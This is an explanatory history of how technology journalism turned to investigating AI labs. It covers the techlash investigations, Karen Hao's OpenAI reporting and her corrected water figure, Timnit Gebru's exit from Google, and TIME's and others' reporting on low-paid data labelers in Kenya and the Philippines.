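# How technology journalists came to investigate AI labs

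## How technology was covered before reporters investigated AI labs

Technology journalism covers how people develop, sell and use technology. Since about 2020, a growing part of it has examined frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Reporters obtain internal documents, interview current and former employees, and compare what a lab tells the public with what it does. This is a form of accountability reporting, in which journalists check whether a powerful body's conduct matches its duties, promises or public statements.

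Technology reporters had mostly not done the kind of accountability reporting that political reporters have done for generations. David Streitfeld, who covered the industry for The New York Times, said in Nieman Reports' *Access, Accountability Reporting and Silicon Valley* (2016) that the field had no great tradition of such work and no Woodward and Bernstein to look back on. For decades, most coverage was about products and company founders.

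### Reviews, launches and founders

Technology reporting grew with the personal computer. In the early 1980s, newspapers suddenly began selling a lot of computer advertising, and coverage expanded with it, Adrienne LaFrance writes in Nieman Reports. The companies were small and easy for reporters to visit. Steven Levy, who published his first story about computer hackers in 1982, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that in 1984 he phoned Microsoft to say he was coming and ended up in Bill Gates's office with no press officer in the room.

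Magazines such as PCMag and Wired, and later websites such as CNET and Engadget, mainly published reviews for people deciding what to buy. In *On the fine art of technology reviews*, the reviewer Ian Betteridge (2024) recalls starting nearly thirty years earlier with a Lexmark printer for designers, whose launch was Betteridge's first press conference. Reviewing had a strict ethic of its own. "You owe nothing to the people who made the product," Betteridge wrote (quoted in One Man & His Blog, 2024). But even a harsh review judged only the product, not how the company treated its staff or what its managers knew about harm to users.

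A few days before a launch, a company's press office would brief chosen reporters and lend each of them the product to test. In return, the reporters accepted an embargo, agreeing not to publish before a set time. This arrangement can improve reviews, since a reporter can judge a phone better after a week of testing than after an afternoon, but it also lets the company choose when coverage appears and who gets early access. Under Steve Jobs, Apple turned its launches into spectacles. When the first iPhone went on sale, Engadget ran a live blog from the queues outside Apple's shops.

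Reporters also wrote profiles of founders. In CJR's *We need a new model for tech journalism* (2018), James Ball describes the standard plot, in which a lowly employee finds some online task absurdly hard, builds a better way in his spare time, quits, moves into his parents' garage and ends up rich. Such stories left out the ousted co-founders, the lawsuits and the scramble for venture capital. They could also soon look mistaken. In 1999 Ad Age described Pets.com as a contender on its way to the Super Bowl, months before it became one of the best-known failures of the dot-com crash.

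Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had worked in both technology PR and technology reporting, measured how the press covered the big technology companies. She told Emerald Publishing, which published her book on the subject, that she had collected more than 250,000 articles with a media-monitoring tool. In a typical year before 2017, coverage peaked at product launches and business news. In *How Pack Journalism and Predictable Crisis PR Responses Have Influenced the Techlash* (2021), a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, she said that stories about privacy, layoffs and failures had run all along but drew so much less attention that she had to look for them. She calls this pattern of coverage "product journalism". Because the peaks measure the volume of coverage, they are good evidence of what editors gave space to but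 weaker evidence of how uncritical any given article was.

### Why a reporter had reason to be gentle

Access journalism is reporting that depends on a company's goodwill for interviews, early products or briefings. Companies rarely told reporters outright what to write. In Digiday's *Confessions of a tech reporter*, an anonymous reporter said that everyone gets the press releases, but a reporter who doesn't "play the game" won't get the big interviews, and start-ups remember who was always positive. The same reporter had covered finance for three years without writing a story from a PR pitch, while a technology blogger could fill the day with stories picked from the pitches in an inbox.

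The largest companies could be choosier still. Apple decides who attends its events and naturally picks people likely to stay on message, according to ITWriting's *Your favourite article on The Register*. The writer of that post does not accuse the favoured reporters of bias and thinks most of them write what they believe. They do know, consciously or otherwise, that drifting too far from the company's preferred line carries a risk. Rose Eveleth, in Tow Center's *Critical Reporting and Its Challenges*, goes further and calls Apple and Google "masters of grooming reporters". (The Tow Center is a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school.)

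Companies also put pressure on reporters through nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid someone to reveal specified information. LaFrance refused to sign one on her first visit to Facebook's Washington office. Ball, writing two years later, describes such agreements as a normal condition of entry to the tech giants' offices. An NDA is more restrictive than an embargo, which lapses at a set time and rests mostly on custom. A company can go to court to enforce an NDA, which may have no end date. Loose Wire Blog's *Guidance for PR* makes roughly this distinction, promising to keep embargoes but asking press officers not to send NDAs without a really good justification.

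Companies also tried to set the terms of interviews after they had ended. After LaFrance interviewed an Apple product manager, a spokesman told her that Apple presumed the conversation was "on background", meaning that a reporter may use the information but not name the speaker. Companies gave journalists gifts, too. HP sent LaFrance a bright pink laptop she had not asked for, and she returned it. A columnist at the British trade paper Mobile News cheerfully described receiving a free handset one week and a concert ticket the next.

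Critics had reason to worry about retaliation. After Sarah Lacy, the editor of PandoDaily, wrote about sexism at Uber, the Uber executive Emil Michael suggested paying for opposition research on journalists. The investor Peter Thiel put $10 million into the lawsuit that bankrupted Gawker Media in 2016. Newsrooms also depended on technology companies for readers and money. LaFrance cites estimates that Facebook supplied up to a quarter of all website visits, and that Facebook, Google and a few other technology firms took 65% of the $60 billion spent on internet advertising in 2015.

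Publishers also had financial reasons to favor product coverage over investigations. As advertising rates fell, product recommendations appealed to publishers because they earn a commission when a reader buys. An executive quoted by CJR called it "a high-margin business". An investigation can take half a year and earn no commission. Ed Targett, founder of the technology site The Stack, told Press Gazette that the vast majority of technology publications still depended heavily on traffic. The Stack instead relied on private events and content that technology vendors sponsor.

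Uncritical coverage harmed readers. Uber advertised that its typical New York driver made $90,000 a year for a 40-hour week, and news programmes repeated the figure. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later found that Uber had exaggerated drivers' earnings, and drivers received nearly $20 million in a settlement. Micah Loewinger, who tells the story in WNYC Studios' *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, faults the many journalists who interviewed Silicon Valley executives without pressing them on such claims. Ball thinks the coverage hurt the companies too, because Facebook could have dealt with hard questions about moderation as it grew if it had faced them early.

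### Four investigations and the method they built

The techlash, the turn of public and press opinion against large technology companies from about 2016, had earlier roots. Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents on government surveillance convinced many journalists that the industry deserved investigation, according to the Tow Center's *Investigation and Accountability*. Two years later, Streitfeld and Jodi Kantor published an account in The New York Times of working life at Amazon. Over more than six months, they interviewed over 100 current and former employees, many of whom Streitfeld found by searching LinkedIn. Several interviewees besides the one quoted described people crying at their desks, the detail that readers remembered, so the claim rested on more than one person's grievance.

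Theranos, a private company, said it could draw and test blood cheaply and without a needle. Early coverage was glowing. John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal became curious after reading a flattering New Yorker profile of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and in 2015 he reported that the technology did not work as she claimed. Former employees told him that the company's own machine handled only a small share of the tests it sold. He also compared Theranos's results with ordinary laboratories' results for the same people. A federal criminal investigation followed, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

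In March 2017 Mike Isaac of The New York Times reported that Uber used a tool named Greyball to show a false version of its app to officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Current and former employees described the tool and supplied internal documents. Uber at first defended the tool as a protection against abusive riders, but within days said it would stop using it against regulators. The Justice Department opened an inquiry.

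The Cambridge Analytica story broke a year later in the London Observer and The New York Times. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy, gave reporters documents and, unusually, let them name him. The documents showed that the firm had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz taken by some of their friends, and that most of those users had never agreed to it. Mark Zuckerberg had to testify before Congress, Cambridge Analytica shut down, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion.

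In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, which used the company's own research as evidence. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving Facebook. They included slides in which Facebook's researchers concluded that Instagram worsened body-image problems for a substantial minority of teenage girls. Facebook said the newspaper had mischaracterized the research. It also paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and Haugen testified to the Senate. She is a standard example of a whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, a legislature or the public. The law protects only some such reports. Haugen filed hers with the securities regulator, arguing that Facebook had misled its shareholders.

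In all four cases, reporters compared a public claim with something that its author had not meant them to see. Most of their sources had to stay anonymous, which means that the reporter knows who they are but does not publish their names. The reporter can therefore check that a source held the job in question and could have seen the events. Readers can't, so documents and second witnesses matter a great deal. Documents may also narrow an accusation. In 2016 former Facebook workers told Gizmodo that they had routinely suppressed news of interest to conservatives, and Zuckerberg said there was no evidence of it. The Guardian then obtained Facebook's guidelines for editors on how to "inject" or "blacklist" topics. LaFrance thinks these gave a more nuanced picture than either side had.

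Other reporters did not need an insider, because they could test the system itself. In 2016, ProPublica investigated software that scores criminal defendants' risk. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of the practice, treats that investigation as foundational. ProPublica and a newer outlet, The Markup, combine statistical analysis of a system's behaviour with interviews and documents.

One critic of the new coverage was Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, which campaigns against the techlash. On the foundation's podcast, he objected that reporters kept writing that facial recognition was biased, although by his account a US government evaluation of about a hundred algorithms had found about ten with no bias at all. His guest, Weiss-Blatt, partly agreed, saying that journalists watch what the leading papers cover and follow them, and that if the media have a bias, it is towards conflict. The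 complaint is fair when an article repeats a frame many others have already used, but it is much weaker against an investigation based on the company's own slides.

Not all technology journalists changed how they worked. For *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2020) conducted semi-structured interviews with technology journalists and editors in the UK. They sorted the answers using the "hierarchy of influences", a model that separates the pressures on news into levels, from the individual reporter through newsroom routines and employers to outside institutions and society. The interviewees were balancing several demands at once, as the title suggests, and managing their relations with companies strategically. The paper concludes that technology journalism remained "interlaced with the technology industry" in ways that may undercut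 the calls for more independent work. The interviews show that the older habits were still part of daily practice three years after the supposed turn, although an interview study of one country can't show how common each compromise was.

### What carried over to AI labs, and what was different

Launch stories and access journalism both carried over into AI coverage. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reports that nearly 60% of the articles on AI in a 2018 study of UK coverage were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements. Access journalism also continued, though Zuckerberg had largely stopped seeing reporters by then. For a profile of Anthropic, Levy sat in on company meetings and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. Levy told CJR in 2025 that AI companies "want their stories told", and he defends such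 access on the grounds that a reporter inside a company collects details that critics can use afterwards. That is true, but the company still chooses which meetings the reporter attends.

During the techlash, reporters got into the habit of finding former employees, asking for documents and comparing what they learned with companies' public statements. Each step was harder with AI labs. Publicly traded companies must file regular reports on their finances, lawsuits and risks, so a reporter covering Meta or Google could start with those. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in the early 2020s and filed very little. A complaint like Haugen's, which accused a listed company of misleading its shareholders, was also a less obvious option for their staff.

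The labs were also small. OpenAI had a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Amazon had well over 100,000 when Kantor and Streitfeld looked for a hundred to interview. At a company of OpenAI's size, only a handful of people may have attended a given meeting, so a manager who reads a quotation from it can narrow down who the source was.

Those people also had a lot to lose. Besides NDAs, a technology worker may sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticize a company, even with true or public facts. Under an NDA alone, a former employee could still call the company reckless based on public knowledge, because an NDA covers only secrets. Much of the pay at a start-up comes as equity, which employees earn in instalments over several years. The part already earned, in shares or in rights like shares, is called vested equity. At a private company,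 the holder usually can't sell it on an open market and has to wait for a sale that the company permits, so even someone who has left may depend on the former employer's goodwill for most of their savings.

AI labs' technical claims were also hard to check. Carreyrou could check Theranos's results by sending the same person's blood to a second laboratory. Anyone could type questions into ChatGPT, but only OpenAI and the testers it invited could examine a model before release, and outsiders couldn't see the training data or any safety results the company kept private. To find out whether a lab had tested a model properly, a reporter needed a source who had seen the testing.

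Some of those insiders were afraid of what they were building. Levy gives this as one reason the labs let journalists in at all: "They're involved in something pretty scary". In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Haugen and the Theranos employees had worried about harm to users and patients, which a reporter could document. Much of what AI staff feared had not happened yet, so there were no victims to interview. But reporters could check whether the labs had kept their safety commitments, which were public promises about testing, resources or limits meant to reduce harm from their models.

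## The first reports from inside OpenAI and Google, 2020

In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published a profile of OpenAI by Karen Hao, who covered AI for the magazine. Hao compared what went on in OpenAI's office with the promises in its 2018 charter. The charter said that OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human abilities, and that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else to do so.

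### Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI

OpenAI let Hao spend three days at its office. She conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because the company had not authorized them to speak or because they feared retaliation.

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) begins with an annual staff vote on when AGI will arrive, in which half the lab bet on some time in the next 15 years. Employees took OpenAI's charter so seriously that the company tied their pay to how well they adhered to it, and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

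Hao concluded that competition and the need for money had worn away OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. The lab began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research, code and patents. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, in which investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and soon afterwards took $1 billion from Microsoft. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch, by then it was keeping some projects secret, making employees sign NDAs and forbidding them to talk to the press. Critics also accused it of overstating its results, and they thought it was exaggerating the danger when it withheld the code of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

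Hao later called the profile "the story that enraged OpenAI" in a headline. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board, agreed with the criticism and said he didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to develop AI safely. Others thought Hao had been unfair. Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, had criticized OpenAI himself but complained that the article had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit.

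He had a point, because OpenAI itself had announced the for-profit arm and the Microsoft investment. Hao's new material was testimony about secrecy and the company's obsession with its image, much of it from people she couldn't name. She did not show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise. But it was fair for a reporter to ask how open a lab called OpenAI was, and readers had reason to want to know that the company had changed, even if it had broken no specific promise.

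Evidence of a specific breach of OpenAI's charter came out years later. The charter's "merge-and-assist" clause promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made preserving that clause his top demand during the Microsoft negotiations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. This is Amodei's account, as reported by The New Yorker and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but a contract clause is easier to verify than an impression of a company's culture. If he is right, the conflict that Hao described in general terms had already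 weakened a charter commitment months before her article appeared.

OpenAI has since dated its commercial turn to 2017, two years before the public saw a for-profit structure. In *The truth Elon left out*, a reply to Musk's claims in court, the company says that its leaders and Musk agreed that year that a for-profit structure would come next, and that the talks ended when the leaders refused to give Musk full control. Musk had quoted from Brockman's private journal, which he obtained through legal discovery, a power that reporters don't have. OpenAI says that he quoted it selectively.

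### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

The first reports from inside Google followed in December 2020, and this time reporters got the documents within days. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was well known for a 2018 study that found facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. In 2020 she and several colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. The risks included the models' environmental impact and biases. Google was already using one of these models in its search engine.

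Simonite (2021) reconstructed the dispute for Wired in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, called Gebru into a last-minute video meeting and ordered her to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several members of her team. Gebru had until the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then sent Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to her but not give her a copy. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the list included a complaint that the paper was too bleak but no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

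The next Tuesday she sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. In it she told them to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference", and accused Google of silencing marginalized people.

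Kacholia replied the following day that Google could not agree to the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the mailing-list message were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her, but Google has maintained that she resigned.

Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) had seen the mailing-list email when they reported her exit in The New York Times on December 3. The newsletter Platformer then printed it in full, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, along with an email to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Google declined to comment to Fortune (2020) but referred reporters to Dean's leaked email, and when VentureBeat asked for comment, a spokesperson sent a link to Platformer's copy. Google confirmed that the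 text was genuine by directing reporters to it.

"Fired" describes Gebru's departure more accurately than "resigned", although Dean wrote that Google accepted and respected "her decision to resign". Gebru had said she might leave at a later date if Google did not meet a condition. Google rejected the condition, chose an earlier date and cited her conduct, which an employer does not need to do when it accepts a resignation.

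The emails are less conclusive about the review. According to Dean, the authors gave one day's notice when Google requires two weeks, and they ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers and had told the press and policy staff about it before she started writing. She said those staff had done nothing in two months but ask for updates. Dean did write in his email that somebody approved the paper for submission before the later reviewers objected to it.

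Nobody outside Google knows who those reviewers were, so the company's motive remains unproven. A Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads" (reprinted in HOLO, 2021). That fits the theory that Google was protecting its products, but the remark is one unnamed person's view of the process in general. Many of the AI researchers who passed the paper around found it neither controversial nor particularly remarkable, which makes Google's determination to stop it harder to understand. The paper appeared in 2021 in the proceedings of a computing conference. Its author list, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, gives Margaret Mitchell's name as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

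About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter of protest. Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, and Google suspended her. It fired her on February 19, 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company.

That same day Dean sent staff a memo on what would change after an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit. Axios, which obtained the memo, reported in *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) that Google would tie vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, streamline its process for publishing research and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. CNN Business reported that Google would also more than double its employee retention staff. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled the situation with more sensitivity,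 but Bloomberg noted that he did not apologize to Gebru directly.

Google refused to say what the inquiry had found. According to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), Gebru tweeted that the company was now promising, "without holding anyone accountable", some of the things she had presumably lost her job for requesting. The changes Axios listed did not include her first request, a right for authors to learn who had objected to their work.

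### *Empire of AI* and the water figure

Hao kept reporting on OpenAI, and in May 2025 she published a book, *Empire of AI*. She relied on interviews with about 300 people and on correspondence, internal chat messages and other documents. OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book, and Altman criticized it on social media.

She compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which take labor and natural resources from poorer places and present the result as progress for everyone. In her account, OpenAI, funded by billions from Microsoft, set a pace that only a handful of giant companies could match, and the belief that AGI would benefit all humanity was somewhat messianic. By the summer of 2023, even OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was worried about how the company was handling its technology. The publisher, Penguin Random House, also promotes the book's inside account of Altman's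 brief dismissal that year. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a book about Altman, came out at almost the same time and drew on mostly the same sources, so where the two books agree, they confirm each other less than two separate investigations would.

*Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction, but a chapter on AI's environmental impact contained a large mistake. Google had proposed a data center in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, and told the government that it could use 169 liters of drinking water a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what the town's 88,000 residents used, because she took their 2019 use to be 5.1 million liters. That figure was in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters, so the residents had used about 5.1 billion liters and the data center could use 1.045 times as much.

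Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington (the movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), noticed that the numbers could not be right. Masley (2025) divided the town's supposed consumption by its population and got less than a glass of water per person per day for all uses. He then found a local document showing that the water system serving Cerrillos and its neighbors supplied about 230 liters per person per day.

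Hao replied under Masley's post that the figure had come from a freedom of information request and had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the water agency whether it had confused liters with cubic meters, but never got an answer. The two then asked Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the story, who corroborated the number, and Hao kept it. She had suspected the right error, but the sources' agreement was a poor test because they may have seen the same figure, and Masley's division would have settled the matter in a minute.

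Hao acknowledged the mistake on Twitter in November 2025, as WIRED (2025) reported, and published a full correction on her website on December 17. She showed the arithmetic there, thanked Masley and took full responsibility (Hao, 2025). She changed the sentence to say that the data center could use more water than the population of Cerrillos.

She also changed a second passage, which had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the study she cited, that was the amount withdrawn, most of which power plants return to its source. The study's estimate for water consumed, meaning water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large.

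Masley had put the error about Cerrillos at a factor of 4,500, because 169 liters a second was the most Google would be allowed to draw, and a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only about 20% of its limit. Hao refused to apply a discount, arguing that scientists have not agreed on one for proposed data centers and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase. The factor of 1,000 was a plain mistake, and both treat it as one. Their remaining disagreement is about a forecast of water use, and Masley's discount is based largely on a single site. Even so, "could use" doesn't make it clear to readers that the figure is a maximum.

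Masley praised the corrections. The mistake had no bearing on what Hao's sources had told her about OpenAI, but it kept coming up in discussions of the book. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, released a podcast in which Bateman and Masley (2026) discussed data centers. The blurb said the podcast would explain why a bestselling book had overestimated "AI's water use" a thousandfold. The blurb was wrong too, because Hao had copied the data center's figure correctly and understated the town's.

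## TIME's Kenya investigation and later reporting on data labelers

Hao's main sources and Gebru had worked inside the labs. Data labelers, who sort, rate or write material used to train or filter AI models, usually work for contractors instead, and many don't know which lab will use their work. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo of TIME connected a group of labelers in Kenya to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than two months earlier. The workers took home $2 an hour or less.

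### Why labs need labelers, and why the work is hard to trace

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it reproduced the racism and violence in them. Even a team of hundreds would have needed decades to clean the text by hand. Perrigo (2023) explains in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI therefore built a second AI system to act as a filter. People read sample passages and labeled those that contained hate speech, violence or sexual abuse, and the filter learned from these labels to recognize similar text. OpenAI could then use it to catch ChatGPT's worst answers before users saw them and to remove toxic passages from the training data of later models.

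Labelers also teach chatbots how to answer. Dzieza (2023) describes the process in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, an article for The Verge and New York magazine. Contractors first write questions and good answers, including polite refusals to help with crimes, and the model trains on these examples. Other contractors then prompt the model and pick the better of two replies. Engineers train a second model to imitate those choices so that it can score far more replies than people could. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A labeler who marks a confident but wrong answer as accurate may teach the model to give answers that only sound right.

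Labs mostly buy this work from data vendors. One of the largest is Scale AI in San Francisco, whose customers have included OpenAI, Meta and the US military. Scale recruited labelers through a separate website, Remotasks, and the two companies' sites did not mention each other. In the Philippines, a further intermediary, the local company Smart Ecosystem Philippines, enlisted freelancers to work in offices it leased from local businesses. Another vendor, Surge AI, appeared to own at least three generic-looking job sites, but its chief executive would not confirm or deny this to Dzieza.

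Vendors say their clients demand this secrecy because the labels reveal what a lab is building. Vendors assign projects code names, such as Whale Segment and Pillbox Bratwurst, and tell workers not to discuss them even with colleagues. Several labelers found out whom they were working for only by asking the chatbot they were training. A labeler willing to talk might therefore know nothing about the lab, and few people at the lab would know what the labeler earned. A reporter needed a contract, an invoice or an intermediary to connect the labeler to the lab.

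### What TIME found in Kenya

Perrigo had hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and its contractor Sama, including workers' payslips. Sama is based in San Francisco, employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India, and markets itself as an "ethical AI" company that has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Perrigo also interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four asked him not to name them because they feared for their livelihoods.

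OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. About three dozen workers, split into three teams, labeled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 in a nine-hour shift, which at the upper figure left just over two minutes for each. Sama said the target was 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes per passage.

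All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of abuse committed in front of a child. "That was torture," he said. Sama offered sessions with counselors, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful and rare, because managers pressed them to label more. One said that Sama had repeatedly refused requests for individual counseling. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

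The evidence of psychological harm is weaker than the evidence about pay. Perrigo could check wages against payslips, but the accounts of trauma came from four of about 36 workers, and he cited no medical records. Still, the four gave consistent accounts of the counseling. Sama described the counseling staff were entitled to, but that doesn't show whether workers with quotas could take an hour off to use it.

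OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the filter in ChatGPT, which was the hardest thing to establish. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse any task without a penalty.

Sama ended the contracts eight months early, and the two companies gave Perrigo different explanations. In February 2022 Sama had begun a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, and had delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under "C4", OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had sent instructions about illegal categories only after work began, and that it cancelled all its work for OpenAI after its staff in East Africa raised concerns.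 Sama also dismissed people who had failed to vet the request. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted C4 material. It said it had not opened the images, so it could not confirm what was in them.

All four employees said managers told them instead that Sama was dropping OpenAI because of an article Perrigo had published on February 14, 2022. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* described people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior executives: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Both explanations may be true, since a company already losing business over one client's disturbing content had more reason to get rid of another's.

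Most of the labelers moved to projects that did not pay the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to such material. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker recalled.

### The pay gap, worked through

Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, the junior labelers who made up most of the teams took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they exceeded every target. The senior staff who checked their work could take home up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but declined to say which jobs paid near the top.

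| Whose figure | Take-home pay per hour | Take-home pay per nine-hour shift | Share of the $12.50 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, lowest | $1.32 | $11.88 | 10.6% |
| Perrigo, highest | $2.00 | $18.00 | 16.0% |
| Sama, lowest | $1.46 | $13.14 | 11.7% |
| Sama, highest | $3.74 | $33.66 | 29.9% |

Sama said the $12.50 covered infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of team leaders and quality analysts as well as labelers, so the other 84 to 89% was not all profit. The comparison also sets after-tax wages against a pre-tax price. Only Sama's accounts would show its margin on the project, and the article did not include them.

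But the gap does show that OpenAI could have raised the labelers' wages at little cost. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours. If labelers worked all those hours, doubling their take-home pay would have cost about $21,000 at the lowest wage or $32,000 at the highest, plus tax. When the article came out, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so to judge whether the pay was low for Nairobi, Perrigo compared it with the minimum for a receptionist in the city, $1.52 an hour, which is more than an agent took home. Employers normally calculate a minimum wage before tax, so the real difference was smaller. Sama had told Quartz Africa, in a statement that Condia quotes, that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double the minimum wage. That is hard to reconcile with the hourly range it gave TIME, unless the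 monthly figures leave out bonuses or describe other staff. Twenty nine-hour shifts at $3.74 come to $673, over twice the top of the monthly range.

The workers answered the defense of local wages partly by saying they had not known what they were agreeing to. In a July 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament, they said their temporary contracts had not sufficiently described the job. A wage that is reasonable for labeling pictures of cars may not be reasonable for reading about child abuse all day. Sama seems to have accepted this, since it paid a bonus for explicit content.

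### Remotasks in Kenya and the Philippines

Soon after TIME's article appeared, someone posted it in a WhatsApp group of Kenyan labelers. One member, whom Dzieza calls Victor, worked through Remotasks and didn't know Scale AI owned it until Dzieza told him. The instructions for one of his tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably been training ChatGPT too, for about $3 an hour.

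Dzieza had spent six months talking to more than two dozen labelers around the world and had signed up for Remotasks himself. The instructions for labeling clothes in photographs ran to 43 printed pages. Labelers in Kenya said Remotasks paid about $5 to $10 an hour when it arrived, but by early 2023 those Dzieza interviewed were getting $1 to $3. Americans on the same platform generally earned $10 to $25. A Scale spokesperson, Anna Franko, said the company's economists considered the skills required and the regional cost of living "to ensure fair and competitive compensation". The cost of living could justify lower pay in Kenya than in the United States, but it doesn't explain why Kenyan pay fell. Former Scale employees gave a better explanation when they described a system like surge pricing that adjusted rates to the number of labelers available.

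Work also came and went without warning. Victor woke every three hours at night to check for tasks and once labeled elbows, knees and heads in photographs for 36 hours straight. Some people still wanted the work. Victor was enthusiastic about AI, and a woman in Texas who chatted with a Google DeepMind bot for about $14 an hour enjoyed the job and preferred it to working at a discount store.

The Washington Post then found that Remotasks often failed to pay even these rates in full. For *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, Tan and Cabato (2023) interviewed 36 current and former freelancers in the Philippines, and 34 of them said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. One woman spent four hours on a task that should have earned her $2 and received 30 cents. Another freelancer expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. The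 minimum wage in the Philippines was $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region.

Franko told the Post that delays or interruptions to payments were "exceedingly rare". The interviews alone could not disprove that, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, and those interviewed were a small fraction of the more than 240,000 workers Remotasks advertised. But the reporters had also gained access to the platform's internal messaging system, where supervisors often posted notices of late or missing payments, sometimes several in a month for one project. A former employee of the Philippine subsidiary said executives had told staff to say they were fixing payment problems even when they weren't.

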